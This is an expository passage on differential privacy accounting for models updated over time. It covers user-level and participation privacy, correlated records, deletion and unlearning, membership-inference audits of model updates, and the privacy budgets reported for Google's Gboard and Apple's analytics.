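Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly protect a user who contributes records to several tasks. Their main experiments use ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ on sequences of up to 20 tasks, but that ε is correct only for a user with a single record. For a user with one record in each of 20 tasks, adding the guarantees gives ε = 60. If each task's guarantee came from a zCDP bound of ρ = 0.17, the Rényi total would give about 16.

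The model also forgets more under private training. It learned new tasks about as well with privacy as without, but after 15 more, its accuracy on early tasks fell to 44%, compared with 51% without privacy. The proposed method reduces this forgetting by reusing directions from updates that are already private, which adds no privacy loss.

### Hiding that someone took part

Record-level accounting usually compares two streams position by position. Suppose the service trains whenever 1,000 new reports have arrived, instead of once a month. If Ada adds a report, the last report in her batch moves to the next one, and the same shift repeats in later batches, so every batch from hers onward differs in one report. The total of ε = 0.33 covers one changed batch, but composition over 120 changed batches gives 3.88.

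Chan and colleagues study this problem as participation privacy. Two streams are neighbours if inserting or deleting one event turns one into the other, with everything after it shifted by one place. They randomise the batch sizes. Events wait in a queue, and the system repeatedly draws a size between U and 2U and removes that many events from the front. If Ada's batch is one larger than it would have been without her, all later batches contain the same events in both cases. The two sizes are almost equally likely, so an observer learns little from the difference. Release dates are also visible, so the system schedules releases from a noisy running total of the batch sizes. They prove that one insertion then affects at most two adjacent batches.

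The minimum batch size U grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε and δ are the part of the privacy budget that the operator assigns to buffering. For a total guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, split equally between buffering and training, the definition gives U = 124. Each batch has 124 to 248 reports, or about four to seven days of reports at 1,000 a month. The first batch stays in the queue until at least 372 reports have arrived, which takes about eleven days. Later, the queue holds fewer than 496 reports plus an allowance for noise in the schedule. This allowance grows at most roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of reports so far. Training's share of the budget, ε = 0.5, must cover changes in two batches, so the training algorithm has to satisfy ε = 0.25 for a change in one batch.

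An event-level guarantee hides only one event. Someone who reports every month for ten years contributes 120 events, so hiding that person's entire participation requires group privacy or a cap on the number of events each person contributes.

*Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) examines the same shift in running counts. It describes a test centre with one appointment slot per time step, where an extra visitor delays everyone behind them by one slot until an empty slot absorbs the shift. The results 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 may then come from neighbouring streams, although they differ at every position.

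The paper proves that, under the new definition, any private counter whose noise does not depend on the data has error that grows at least roughly as T^(1/3) over T steps. This includes the tree and matrix mechanisms, whose error under the usual definition grows only with powers of log T. The paper also constructs counters that achieve this slower growth under the new definition. In one test, positive results alternated between common and rare every ten steps, and an attacker who knew this schedule tried to detect one extra positive result at the start. When the counters were set to limit the attacker to 55% correct guesses, one standard counter had nine times the error of the new one, and another had three times.

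### Traces of Ada in later and other records

Suppose the app shows Ada a private chart of her March entry, and she starts going to bed earlier, which changes her later reports. The record-level total compares datasets that differ only in the March report, so it understates how much she could have kept private by not entering it. The user-level total covers these later changes because it allows all her reports to differ. For the first year of the growing archive, the relevant ε is therefore 3.1 rather than 0.59. The record-level total is enough if Ada and other users react only to published models.

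Protecting all of Ada's records does not account for her effect on other people. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, discuss an example by Kifer and Machanavajjhala in which Bob joins a social network and introduces two members, who then connect to each other. Deleting Bob's account and connections leaves the connection between those two members in place. Tschantz, Sen and Datta suggest modelling such effects and requiring that Bob's decision to join have only a limited effect on the output. An operator could test several models or deliberately overestimate the effect, but would still have to know roughly how people influence one another.

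Other people's records may also contain facts about Ada, such as a sleep diary in which her partner writes that she was awake all night. *It's My Data Too* (2025) addresses this for data such as emails by associating each example with several users. Protecting Ada then means protecting every email associated with her, whoever wrote it. The usual method of averaging each user's gradients no longer works because one email belongs to several users' data.

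Capping also becomes harder, because each email kept counts toward the cap of everyone associated with it. Suppose Ada and Ben exchange one email, Ben and Cleo another, and Cleo and Ada a third. With a cap of one email per person, only one of the three emails can stay. In the archive of sleep reports, a cap of three associated reports per person would raise the ten-year ε from 0.78 to at most 2.4. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for who is associated with each record. If the partner's diary entry is associated only with the partner, any information in it about Ada is outside her unit of privacy.

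### The dispute over correlated records

A record that never mentions Ada can still reveal information about her. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) gives an example with two records between 0 and 1, where the second is half the first plus half an independent random number. The system publishes their sum with enough noise to give ε-differential privacy. Changing the first record alone moves the sum by at most 1. But if the first record is 1 instead of 0, the second is also expected to be 0.5 higher, so the expected sum rises by 1.5. The bound on how much the output can change the odds between those two values then increases from a factor of e^ε to e^(1.5ε).

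Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of differential privacy. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that a privacy definition should hide the evidence of a person's participation, and that a single record contains all of this evidence only if records are independent. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) still describes the guarantees as "only meaningful for independent records". But *Improving Utility for Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Correlated Columns using Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) says such an inference is arguably not a privacy violation at all. McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes secrets about you from secrets you supplied, and says differential privacy protects only the second kind. He also points out that blocking all inference about people would prevent science from using data.

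Tschantz and colleagues trace the disagreement to the difference between causation and correlation. In their example, a mother and her son take part in a survey about a genetic disease. If someone changes only the answer she submits, her son's answer stays the same and the effect on the output is at most ε, whether or not the two answers are independent. If her genes had been different, his might have been too, and both answers could change, for a total effect of up to 2ε. The first comparison measures what she risks by answering. The second concerns what the survey as a whole reveals about her, and her son's answer would contribute to that even if she refused to take part.

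Bayesian differential privacy, proposed by Yang and colleagues in 2015, is one attempt to cover the second comparison. Despite its name, it has no particular connection with posterior draws. Let xᵢ be the record under attack and x_K the records that the adversary already knows. The definition requires

Pr[output | xᵢ, x_K] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output | xᵢ′, x_K]

for every i, every set K and every pair of values xᵢ and xᵢ′. The probabilities average over the unknown records, whose distribution may depend on xᵢ. According to *Adaptive Statistical Learning with Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2019), the definition is equivalent to ordinary differential privacy when records are independent.

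Record-level and user-level loss can differ greatly when one person supplies many similar records. *Optimal Local Bayesian Differential Privacy over Markov Chains* (2022) uses the example of Alice's location over time. Record-level differential privacy limits what an observer who knows her location at every other moment can learn about the remaining one. An observer who knows fewer of her other locations may learn more about that moment, because her locations at neighbouring moments are also evidence of where she was. In the sleep archive, if Ada always reports the same number of hours, learning one report reveals them all, so the relevant loss is user-level.

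However, Bayesian differential privacy is a poor basis for a running total, because its bounds do not in general add over successive releases. *Composition Properties of Bayesian Differential Privacy* (Zhao, 2017) states that they do. Suppose Ada has a condition with probability 1/2. If she has it, her brother has it with probability 1/2, and if she does not, neither does he. A release shows an alarm with probability 10% if neither has the condition, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

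The average probability of an alarm is 30% if Ada has the condition and 10% if she does not. This factor of 3 is the maximum for any record and any prior knowledge. With two releases that use fresh randomness, the probability that both show an alarm is 10% if she has the condition and 1% if she does not. That is a factor of 10, but adding the two bounds, which multiplies the factors, allows only 3 × 3 = 9. The proof that the bounds add assumes the releases are independent given what the adversary knows, but both also depend on her brother's record, which the adversary does not know.

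Zhao also states that the total privacy loss across separate batches is only the largest loss from any one batch. This fails if two siblings always share a condition and are in different batches. If each answers by randomised response with a 3/4 chance of telling the truth, each answer alone changes the odds that they have the condition by a factor of 3, and the two together can change them by a factor of 9.

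The definition also needs a distribution for the records, and that distribution changes every time users react to a new model. For a total that runs over months, it is safer to use ordinary differential privacy with a larger unit, such as a user or a household, and to state which inferences the guarantee does not cover.

### Deleting a record after release

Suppose Ada asks the service in June to delete her January report, and the service does so and draws June's estimate from the posterior given the remaining reports. Her record-level total then stays at ρ = 0.002 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or ε = 0.51. Without the deletion it would have reached 0.59 by December. The five earlier releases remain public, so deletion cannot reduce what they revealed.

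Deleting a record can reveal more about it if releases have no privacy protection. Someone who sees the exact average of 1,000 reports, and then the exact average of the 999 left after a deletion, can calculate the deleted report. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) demonstrated a similar attack on trained models by comparing the original model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the record, and found that differential privacy effectively prevented the attack.

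Deleting some people's records can endanger the people whose records remain. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks that are safe when no records are deleted. But if the system responds to each deletion exactly as if it had retrained from scratch, an adversary who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost all the others by deleting its own.

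*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) separates two requirements. Privacy limits what the whole series of releases reveals. Retroactivity requires future releases to have the same distribution as if the deleted records had never existed. The paper's privacy definition protects a single addition or deletion. Hiding that a user both added and deleted a record requires group privacy for two operations, which weakens the guarantee from (ε, δ) to (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ).

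A fresh monthly draw from the current reports satisfies both requirements if the schedule and the noise do not depend on deleted reports. A service that centres April's prior on March's published draw, as in the earlier example, satisfies only the first. Deleting Ada's March report would cause no further privacy loss, but the report would still influence April's model through the March draw. Unpublished state is riskier because, as *Forget Unlearning* (2022) warns, it can retain information about deleted records and affect many later releases. Deletion requests can also depend on earlier outputs, so the choice of who leaves may contain information about Ada. The paper shows that under such requests, protecting deleted records requires privacy for the records still in the database.

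Kaplan and colleagues prove that retroactivity adds no substantial error for private running sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering. *Continual Differential Privacy versus Retroactivity* (Cohen, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem where it does, in which some records act as questions about the others. A private algorithm can stay accurate by storing earlier answers, but if it must also be retroactive, then after a question is deleted it must behave almost as if the question had never been asked. This requirement raises the error from a power of log T, where T is the number of steps, to at least the order of T^(1/18). The gap is real in theory, but T^(1/18) is only about 2.2 after a million steps.

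A private model may already meet a looser standard of deletion. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that an (ε, δ)-differentially private training algorithm produces nearly the same distribution of models with or without any one record. The model therefore needs no further change to remove that record's influence, to within ε and δ. For k records, even a pure ε guarantee weakens to kε. If Ada asks the service to delete everything she has entered over ten years, with a user-level ε of 43, the old models may still reveal a great deal about her.

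## Comparing the computed bound with measured leakage

Suppose the sleep service published exact averages instead of posterior draws. In March it reports that 1,000 users sleep 7.10 hours on average. In April, after ten more people join, it reports 7.11 hours for 1,010 users. Anyone can multiply each average by its number of users and subtract, which gives a total of 81.1 hours for the ten newcomers, or an average of 8.11 hours each.

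*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses published averages to explain why updates are risky. An attacker can reliably tell whether a person is included in a set of averages only by knowing far more facts about that person than there are people averaged. If 10,010 people each answer 200 questions, publishing the average answer to each question therefore hides each person fairly well. But an attacker who also has the averages for the first 10,000 people can calculate the averages for the last ten. Because 200 is far more than ten, the two sets of averages together expose those ten people, even though either set alone would hide them.

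Privacy accounting gives an upper bound on a mechanism's true privacy loss, and a successful attack gives a lower bound, because the mechanism must leak at least as much as the attacker learned.

### From attack success to a lower bound

A privacy audit repeats the training many times, about half the time with a chosen test record in the data. Each time, an attack guesses whether the record was there. Let a be the false-alarm rate and b the miss rate. If the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private, every attack must satisfy

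a + e^ε · b ≥ 1 − δ and b + e^ε · a ≥ 1 − δ,

so the measured rates imply that

ε ≥ log max( (1 − δ − b)/a, (1 − δ − a)/b ).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with Ada's record and 1,000 without it. The attack detects her record in 300 of the first group and raises a false alarm in 100 of the second. The ratio of 30% to 10% gives ε ≥ 1.10. Both rates are estimates, so the auditor replaces them with the unfavourable ends of their confidence intervals. At 95% confidence, the detection rate is at least 27.2% and the false-alarm rate is at most 12.0%, which lowers the bound to ε ≥ 0.81.

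The number of runs also limits the ε the audit can certify. Even if an attack makes no errors in these 2,000 runs, we can conclude only that its false-alarm rate is below 0.37%, so the audit can't certify more than ε = 5.6. Ten times as many runs would raise this limit by only 2.3.

Training thousands of models takes a lot of compute, so some audits use a single run with many test records, each included or left out by a coin flip. Under pure ε-differential privacy, each guess about whether a record was included is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes the calculation as a hypothesis test. The auditor assumes a privacy guarantee holds, computes the probability of so few wrong guesses, and rejects the guarantee if that probability is below a threshold such as 5%. The weakest guarantee that the auditor can reject gives the strongest lower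 bound on leakage. For example, at the 5% threshold, 85 right guesses out of 100 rule out every pure ε up to about 1.25.

### Attacks on two versions of a model

Jagielski and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on updated models, both from 2020. Salem and colleagues reconstructed the features and labels of new records by querying a model before and after a small update. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared versions of generative language models and found that updates made it easier to extract training text.

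Jagielski and colleagues studied whether an attacker can tell that a given record was used in a model update. Their attack queries the model before and after the update and measures its loss on the record, which is how badly the model predicts it. The attack then takes the difference or ratio of the two losses, since the loss should fall more for a record used in the update. The attack needs these detailed scores because Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, combining yes-or-no guesses based on each version is no better than using the guess based on the newer version alone.

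The table gives the accuracy of the best attacks based on the plain loss when the service trains only on the new records. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 50%.

| Data | Model | New records | Newer version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | Logistic regression | 10 | 53% | 72% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Pretrained image network | 250 | 53% | 68% |
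| Purchase histories (Purchase100) | One-layer network | 250 | 51% | 58% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | BERT language model | 10 | 50% | 63% |

With a wider choice of scores, attack accuracy on the clothing images reached 79%, compared with 52% without the older version. It fell to 70% when the update contained 320 records instead of ten, which is consistent with the example of the averages. The attacks also worked better when the new records differed sharply from the old ones, because the model had to change more to fit them.

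A sequence of model versions can also reveal when someone's data was added. After eight updates to the photograph model, the attack gave a fully correct answer, including the right update, in 38% of cases, compared with 6% for random guessing.

Jagielski and colleagues then trained the clothing model's update with DP-SGD and audited it with 400 trials for each ε. At a computed ε of 0.26, the best attack was right about 59% of the records it flagged as members, although a pure guarantee at this ε would allow only 56.5%. An excess this small is within sampling error, which is why audits need confidence intervals. At 98% confidence, the audited values were between 28% and 50% of the computed ε, for computed values from 0.12 to 1.09. (The paper gives the lower bound for precision p as p/(1 − p), but the correct expression is the logarithm of that ratio.)

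When the service retrained on old and new records together, the same audit gave a lower bound of zero. Jagielski and colleagues warn against treating this as robust evidence of safety.

### The best attack on a sequence of averages

The attacks of Jagielski and colleagues combine scores by rules of thumb. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) derives the best possible attack for a simple case. Every month, n new records arrive and the service publishes the exact average of all records so far. The attacker knows the normal distribution that the records follow, the test record, and the month in which it may have entered, but not the other records.

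The best test uses the likelihood ratio, which says how much likelier the published averages are if the record entered than if it didn't. By the chain rule, this ratio is a product with one factor for each release, given the releases before it. In the months before the record enters, the factor is 1 because nothing differs. In the months after, the new average combines the previous one, which the attacker has already seen, with a batch that doesn't contain the record, so the factor is again 1. Only the month of entry, t, remains. Its factor depends on the data only through that month's batch average, which the attacker recovers exactly from two consecutive releases:

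t · (average in month t) − (t − 1) · (average in month t − 1).

Michel and colleagues call this the isolation property. A record k standard deviations from the mean shifts the batch average by k/√n of that average's standard deviation. The shift doesn't depend on the month the record entered or the number of later releases. An attacker who sees only the final average after T months has a signal of k/√(nT), which shrinks as records accumulate.

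Suppose 100 people join each month and Ada's report is three standard deviations from the mean. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an attacker who has the averages from just before and just after her arrival detects her about 16% of the time. An attacker who has only the average after a year detects her about 12% of the time. The formula also explains the questionnaire example. For a typical person with 200 independent answers, k² is about 200, so the signal is 4.5 in a batch of ten but only 0.14 among 10,010 people.

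An attacker who doesn't know the month can compute the ratio for every month and take the largest. Each release adds another chance for a false alarm, so the attack weakens as the number of releases grows. In simulations with up to ten releases, it still did better than an attack on the final average.

For a trained model, the attack uses the change in the weights between two releases instead of the batch average. It checks whether this change points in the direction in which the test record would push the weights, discounting directions in which gradients normally vary a lot. The attack is designed for normally distributed average gradients. If they aren't normally distributed, it loses power, but the audit stays valid because the conversion to ε holds for any attack.

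Michel and colleagues measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen run with the test record above a randomly chosen run without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On a clothing classifier fine-tuned without noise added for privacy, the attack's AUC was close to 1.0, while two of the earlier rules of thumb reached about 0.80 and 0.65.

The main audit used a classifier trained with DP-SGD in five phases, each on a separate part of the data, with the weights released after each phase. The test record, chosen for having the most unusual gradient among 1,000 candidates, was placed in the last phase. The last column of the table gives the AUC of the best possible attack if the whole run behaved like a single Gaussian release with the same ε at δ = 10⁻⁴, which is nearly true of long DP-SGD runs.

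| Computed ε | Audited ε, all versions | Audited ε, final version only | AUC, all versions | AUC of the best possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The computed ε is 13 to 18 times the audited one. Part of this gap arises because each audit had 1,900 rounds and corrected for trying 99 thresholds, so even a perfect attack couldn't have certified an ε above about 4.6. The AUC has no such cap, but it is also well below what the bound permits at ε = 8.

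The month of entry mattered here, unlike in the theory of averages. Later entry gave higher audited values, which Michel and colleagues attribute to smaller average gradients once the model has moved away from its starting point. How to choose the best phase in advance is an open question. An auditor who tries every phase and reports the highest result has to widen the confidence intervals to account for that selection.

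### Whether leakage keeps growing with the total

The accounting adds nothing to Ada's total for later updates that use her record only through published versions, so the isolation property alone doesn't show that her total overstates her loss if it keeps rising after her first month. Michel and colleagues note that isolation fails if the record stays in use in later phases, if the attacker can't see the release just before the record entered, or if the training algorithm carries gradients forward.

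Monthly posterior draws from a stored archive fall under the first exception, and an observer can average them to reduce the noise. How much this helps depends on what else the observer knows.

In the earlier plan with one draw a month from the same 1,000 records, each observer wants to know whether Ada reported 4 or 12 hours. The table gives the highest detection rate each can achieve at a 10% false-alarm rate. The second observer doesn't know the other reports, only that they vary independently around a known mean with a standard deviation of 4 hours.

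| Draws seen | Observer who knows the other 999 reports | Observer who knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| 12 | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| 120 | 27.8% | 11.2% |

Differential privacy assumes the first observer, who really does learn more as the total grows from ε = 0.33 to 3.88. The second observer can remove the noise from the draws but not the uncertainty about the other users, and so gains almost all their knowledge from the first few draws. The total can therefore be large and accurate even when an ordinary attacker has a low success rate.

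Maciazek's attack on Gaussian-process draws, described earlier, levelled off in a similar way as the number of draws grew. The attacker could simulate datasets of the same kind but didn't know the other nine data points. The attack used the average and variance of the drawn functions at the test point's location, which was at a sudden jump in the true function, where one point has an unusually strong effect.

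The computed ε kept rising with each draw, because someone who knew the other nine points could learn more about the tenth from the exact posterior. For a single draw, the attack performed close to chance whenever the computed ε was in single digits. Making the draws more variable left a detectable signal, as the theory of the covariance leak predicts, but smoothing the function more heavily removed that signal.

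### How close audits come to the bound

Audits get much closer to the computed ε when attackers can see everything the privacy proof assumes they can see. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports a one-run audit of DP-SGD that recovered 63% to 84% of the computed ε. With 100 test records, the audit gave tighter bounds than competing methods did with nearly 2,500.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, audited models with a computed ε of 10, using only the final version of each model. Their test records were mislabelled or specially constructed images.

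| Audit | What the attacker sees | Computed ε | Audited ε as a share of computed ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Let's Ask Gauss* | Every training step | Several, including 8 | 63–84% |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Outputs before and after one update | 0.12–1.09 | 28–50% |
| Modi and colleagues | Final model | 10 | 5–35% |
| Michel and colleagues | Weights at each release | 1–8 | 6–8% |

The rows differ in data, models and test records as well as in the attacker's view, so comparing them can't isolate any one cause. Modi and colleagues also used only 200 models with the test record and 200 without it. Strict confidence intervals from so few runs can't certify an ε much above 4, so the researchers extrapolated from a fitted Gaussian curve. They acknowledge that this can inflate the results and that the formal guarantee doesn't always apply.

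These are mostly tests of ordinary DP-SGD on small image datasets. According to Modi and colleagues, there is comparatively little work on auditing alternatives such as DP-FTRL, which shares noise between updates. An attack on DP-FTRL would have to combine several releases to cancel the shared noise, so one that compares only the releases just before and after a record enters could miss much of the leakage. The film-review result above comes from a language model fine-tuned without private noise, and Jagielski and colleagues ran their private audit only on the clothing images.

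### Loose bounds and weak attacks

A gap between the computed bound and the measured leakage can mean that the bound overstates the privacy loss or that a better attack would find more leakage. The bound may be loose for an attacker with a limited view, because composition treats every training step as public. Michel and colleagues, for example, released weights only after every 500 steps. For convex loss functions, the theorems on hidden intermediate models show that keeping steps secret can reduce the privacy loss. Many individual records also have a smaller privacy loss than the worst case. But neither fact lets an operator replace a computed ε of 8 with an audited ε of 0.49.

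An experiment by Modi and colleagues shows how much the audited value can change while the proven bound stays the same. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly removes the records with the largest gradients in each class. The size of a record's gradient depends only on that record and the current private model, so removing the k records with the largest gradients from each of two neighbouring datasets leaves datasets that still differ in at most one record. The Rényi bounds for the steps therefore add up as before.

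At a computed ε of 10, the filter changed the audited values as follows:

| Test record | Handwritten digits, without filter | With filter | Small photographs, without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image built from the data's least variable direction | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

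Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less in these tests, except in one on purchase histories, where it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. The filter removes the test record before the model memorises it. The low audited values therefore apply to records that the filter catches, and are weaker evidence about the roughly 90% of records that stay in training. Modi and colleagues did check other records and found none as exposed as the test record had been without the filter.

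They also tried to defeat the filter by optimising a test image to avoid removal, but the filter still removed it. A stronger attacker, who could choose gradients directly and knew the filter's settings, planted two groups of several hundred records whose effects cancelled out. The filter removed one group, which exposed the other, and the audited ε for the whole group rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This doesn't contradict the bound of 10, which applies to a single record. They couldn't reproduce the attack with ordinary input data.

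HAMP, an earlier defence, shows why failed attacks are weak evidence of privacy. It hides how confident the model is in its predictions but has no differential privacy guarantee. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr broke it in 2024 with an attack that uses only the predicted labels. When Modi and colleagues reproduced this attack, it detected 28.5% of the test records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Against their own filter, also tested without private noise, it detected 0.95%. A new attack could raise the 0.95% figure, but no attack can exceed a correctly proven bound.

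### When an audit exceeds the bound

If the audited ε exceeds the computed one by more than sampling error can explain, the proof doesn't describe the software. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found this in four implementations. Standard analyses cover the noisy sum of gradients, which the software then divides by either the actual batch size or the expected one (the sampling rate times the number of records).

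Under the add-or-remove convention, the two neighbouring datasets have different sizes, so dividing by dataset size gives them different noise scales. An attacker can hardly detect the difference from a single weight, but a large model provides a separate sample of the noise for every weight. The audits covered one training step on datasets of four and five records, where this effect is very strong.

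The leak is much weaker on large datasets but doesn't vanish. With 60,000 records and 1.5 million weights, dividing by the expected batch size gives a signal of about 0.03 standard deviations per step, or 0.9 over 1,000 steps if the attacker sees them all. The leak disappears if the software divides by a number fixed in advance, because the division is then post-processing. Wang, Cui and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of Opacus, a widely used library for private training. The audit measured an ε of about 2.5 on small datasets where Opacus had computed 1.2, but found the computed values accurate on large datasets.

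### Auditing a system without noise

An audit can also test a system that adds no noise to protect privacy. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) tested non-private implementations of DP-SGD with a method that updates its lower bound as observations arrive. Over 2,500 observations, the audit rejected the claimed privacy levels and the bound kept rising. Such a test can expose missing noise or measure how well a particular attack works, but its lower bound can't guarantee a limit on leakage, however many observations it uses.

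Comparing an audited ε for one system with a computed ε for another is misleading because the first is a lower bound on leakage and the second is an upper bound. The 79% attack accuracy on the unprotected clothing model implies only that its ε is at least log(0.79/0.21), or 1.3, so that model may still leak more than a DP-SGD model with a computed ε of 8.

The exact monthly averages are a more extreme case. Detecting Ada 16% of the time at a 10% false-alarm rate proves only that ε is at least 0.49. Yet anyone who knows the other 99 new reports can calculate hers exactly, so the true ε is infinite.

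## What operators of deployed systems count and leave out

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, suggests the next word, completes phrases and ranks the candidates for a half-typed word. The language models behind these features learn from what people type, and Google replaces them with newer versions from time to time. Google publishes a privacy bound for each model, so readers can see what a real operator counts.

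### Gboard, one model at a time

Gboard uses federated learning. In each round, several thousand phones compute updates from their own text, and the server sums the updates and adds noise, usually through DP-FTRL or a related method that correlates noise across rounds. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first model with a formal guarantee was a Spanish next-word model in February 2022, with ρ = 0.81. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports more than 30 models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring δ, the lowest ε limits the change in an observer's odds to a factor of 2.7, while the highest permits a factor of almost 900,000.

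Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that the unit of privacy is one device with all the data on it. This unit is much larger than the 1,024-token sequence that the language model VaultGemma protects, so the two systems' ε values aren't comparable. If someone's phone and tablet both take part in training, group privacy can make that person's ρ four times the value for one device.

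Google can't sample phones uniformly at random, so it doesn't claim the privacy benefit of sampling. A timer on each phone enforces a waiting period between contributions. The privacy bound, ρ, depends on how often one phone can contribute, which depends on how many phones there are. With 6,500 phones in each round, the estimated 830,000 phones in Portugal allow a gap of at most 128 rounds between contributions. The smallest gap in practice was 54 rounds, one phone could contribute up to eight times in 530 rounds, and ρ was 1.86. In Brazil, with an estimated 16.6 million phones, one phone could contribute at most three times in 3,600 rounds, and ρ was 0.45.

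The guarantee covers every intermediate model in a training run, including those Google sends to phones. But Xu and colleagues state that it covers only a single run, and Google has trained several models on Spanish text from Spain. The table combines figures from Xu and colleagues, Xu and Zhang, and *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024). Values marked "about" are conversions between ρ and ε.

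| Spanish model for Spain | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Next word, 2022 | 0.81 | 8.9 |
| Next word, 2023 | 0.35 | 5.37 |
| Next word, 2023, with encrypted aggregation | 0.52 | about 6.7 |
| Candidate ranking, 2023 | 0.89 | 9.01 |
| Next word, 2024 | about 0.15 | 3.42 |
| Candidate ranking, 2024 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| All six | about 2.92 | about 18 |

The last row applies to a phone that contributed as often as allowed to all six runs. Most phones probably contributed less, but a bound that covers every phone must allow for this case. Each new model has a lower ρ than the one it replaced, yet the total rises because anyone who kept the older models can still study them.

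### A limit enforced by the training program

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system, which moves training from phones to servers. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it. The servers process it in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that can prove which software they are running. A key service releases the decryption keys only to programs listed in a policy that Google has posted in a public log. Outsiders can therefore check how the program adds noise, although Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has security limits. In their sample policy, the program stops with an error if its computed ρ exceeds 0.58.

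Because all uploads arrive before training begins, the program can space out each phone's contributions as far as possible. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, this reduced the maximum number of contributions per phone from eight to three and raised the smallest gap between them from 561 rounds to 1,822. Reaching ρ = 0.232 then required a noise level of 5.16 instead of 9.54. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 matched the production model (ρ = 0.641) on typing speed and how often people changed words.

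The new model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for the old one. If Google trained models back to back, it would add about 0.3 to ρ per month under either system. Daly and colleagues give no total across successive models, and the limit in the sample policy applies to a single program.

### Apple's daily allowance

Gboard's guarantee assumes that Google runs the noisy training correctly. Apple's analytics use local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its reports before sending them, so Apple's guarantee also limits what Apple can learn from a report.

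Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the software because Apple had not published its privacy parameters. The settings allowed two reports of new words a day at ε = 2 each, plus ten reports of links into apps, one emoji report and one search report at ε = 1 each, for a daily total of ε = 16. The allowance renewed every day, and any unused part carried over.

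Links into apps did not yet work on Macs, so the actual maximum there was ε = 6 per day, while iPhones running iOS 10.1.1 could reach 14. Even so, someone who typed one emoji every day would reach ε = 365 in a year by simple addition. Rényi accounting, with ρ = ε²/2 for each report, lowers this only to 283 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

These totals assume that an observer can link all the reports from one device. Apple attaches no user or device identifiers to reports, which should make linking harder. Tang and colleagues left the effect of omitting these identifiers to future work.

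Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, written for iOS 11, lists privacy parameters, including ε = 4 for each emoji report, with one report a day, and ε = 2 for each report on the types of health data a person edits. If the daily limits apply to each listed feature separately, they add up to ε = 38 per day. The document says Apple keeps reports for at most 18 months, but it gives no lifetime total for ε. Deleting old reports limits what a later intruder could find, but it doesn't remove what Apple has already learned from them.

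In April 2025, Apple described newer uses of differential privacy in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. It said it does not train its foundation models on users' private personal data or interactions. When users opt in to sharing analytics, Apple collects noisy reports on popular prompts for custom emoji.

Apple also described a way to learn what people's emails are about without collecting them. Apple writes synthetic emails and sends numerical summaries of them to some devices. Each device compares these summaries with a sample of the user's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal of which synthetic email is closest. Apple can then write variations on the ones selected most often and run another round. Each further round that reads the same person's emails adds to that person's privacy loss. Apple's announcement gives no ε for one round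 or for the whole series.

### Why a new budget doesn't erase an old loss

Suppose the sleep service draws from the posterior of the same 1,000 records every month and has an annual limit of ε = 1.18, which is enough for twelve draws. If the operator resets the counter every January, it never shows more than 1.18. But an observer who keeps all the draws can combine them, and the bound after ten years is ε = 3.88.

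A yearly reset would be correct for a single record if the service stopped using old records each January. Google's new system does something similar. Its decryption keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, and after that no program should be able to read the old uploads. Daly and colleagues say that the key service enforces this only on a "best-effort basis". But the same phone can upload data for the next model, and if the unit of privacy is the device, both models count toward its total privacy loss.

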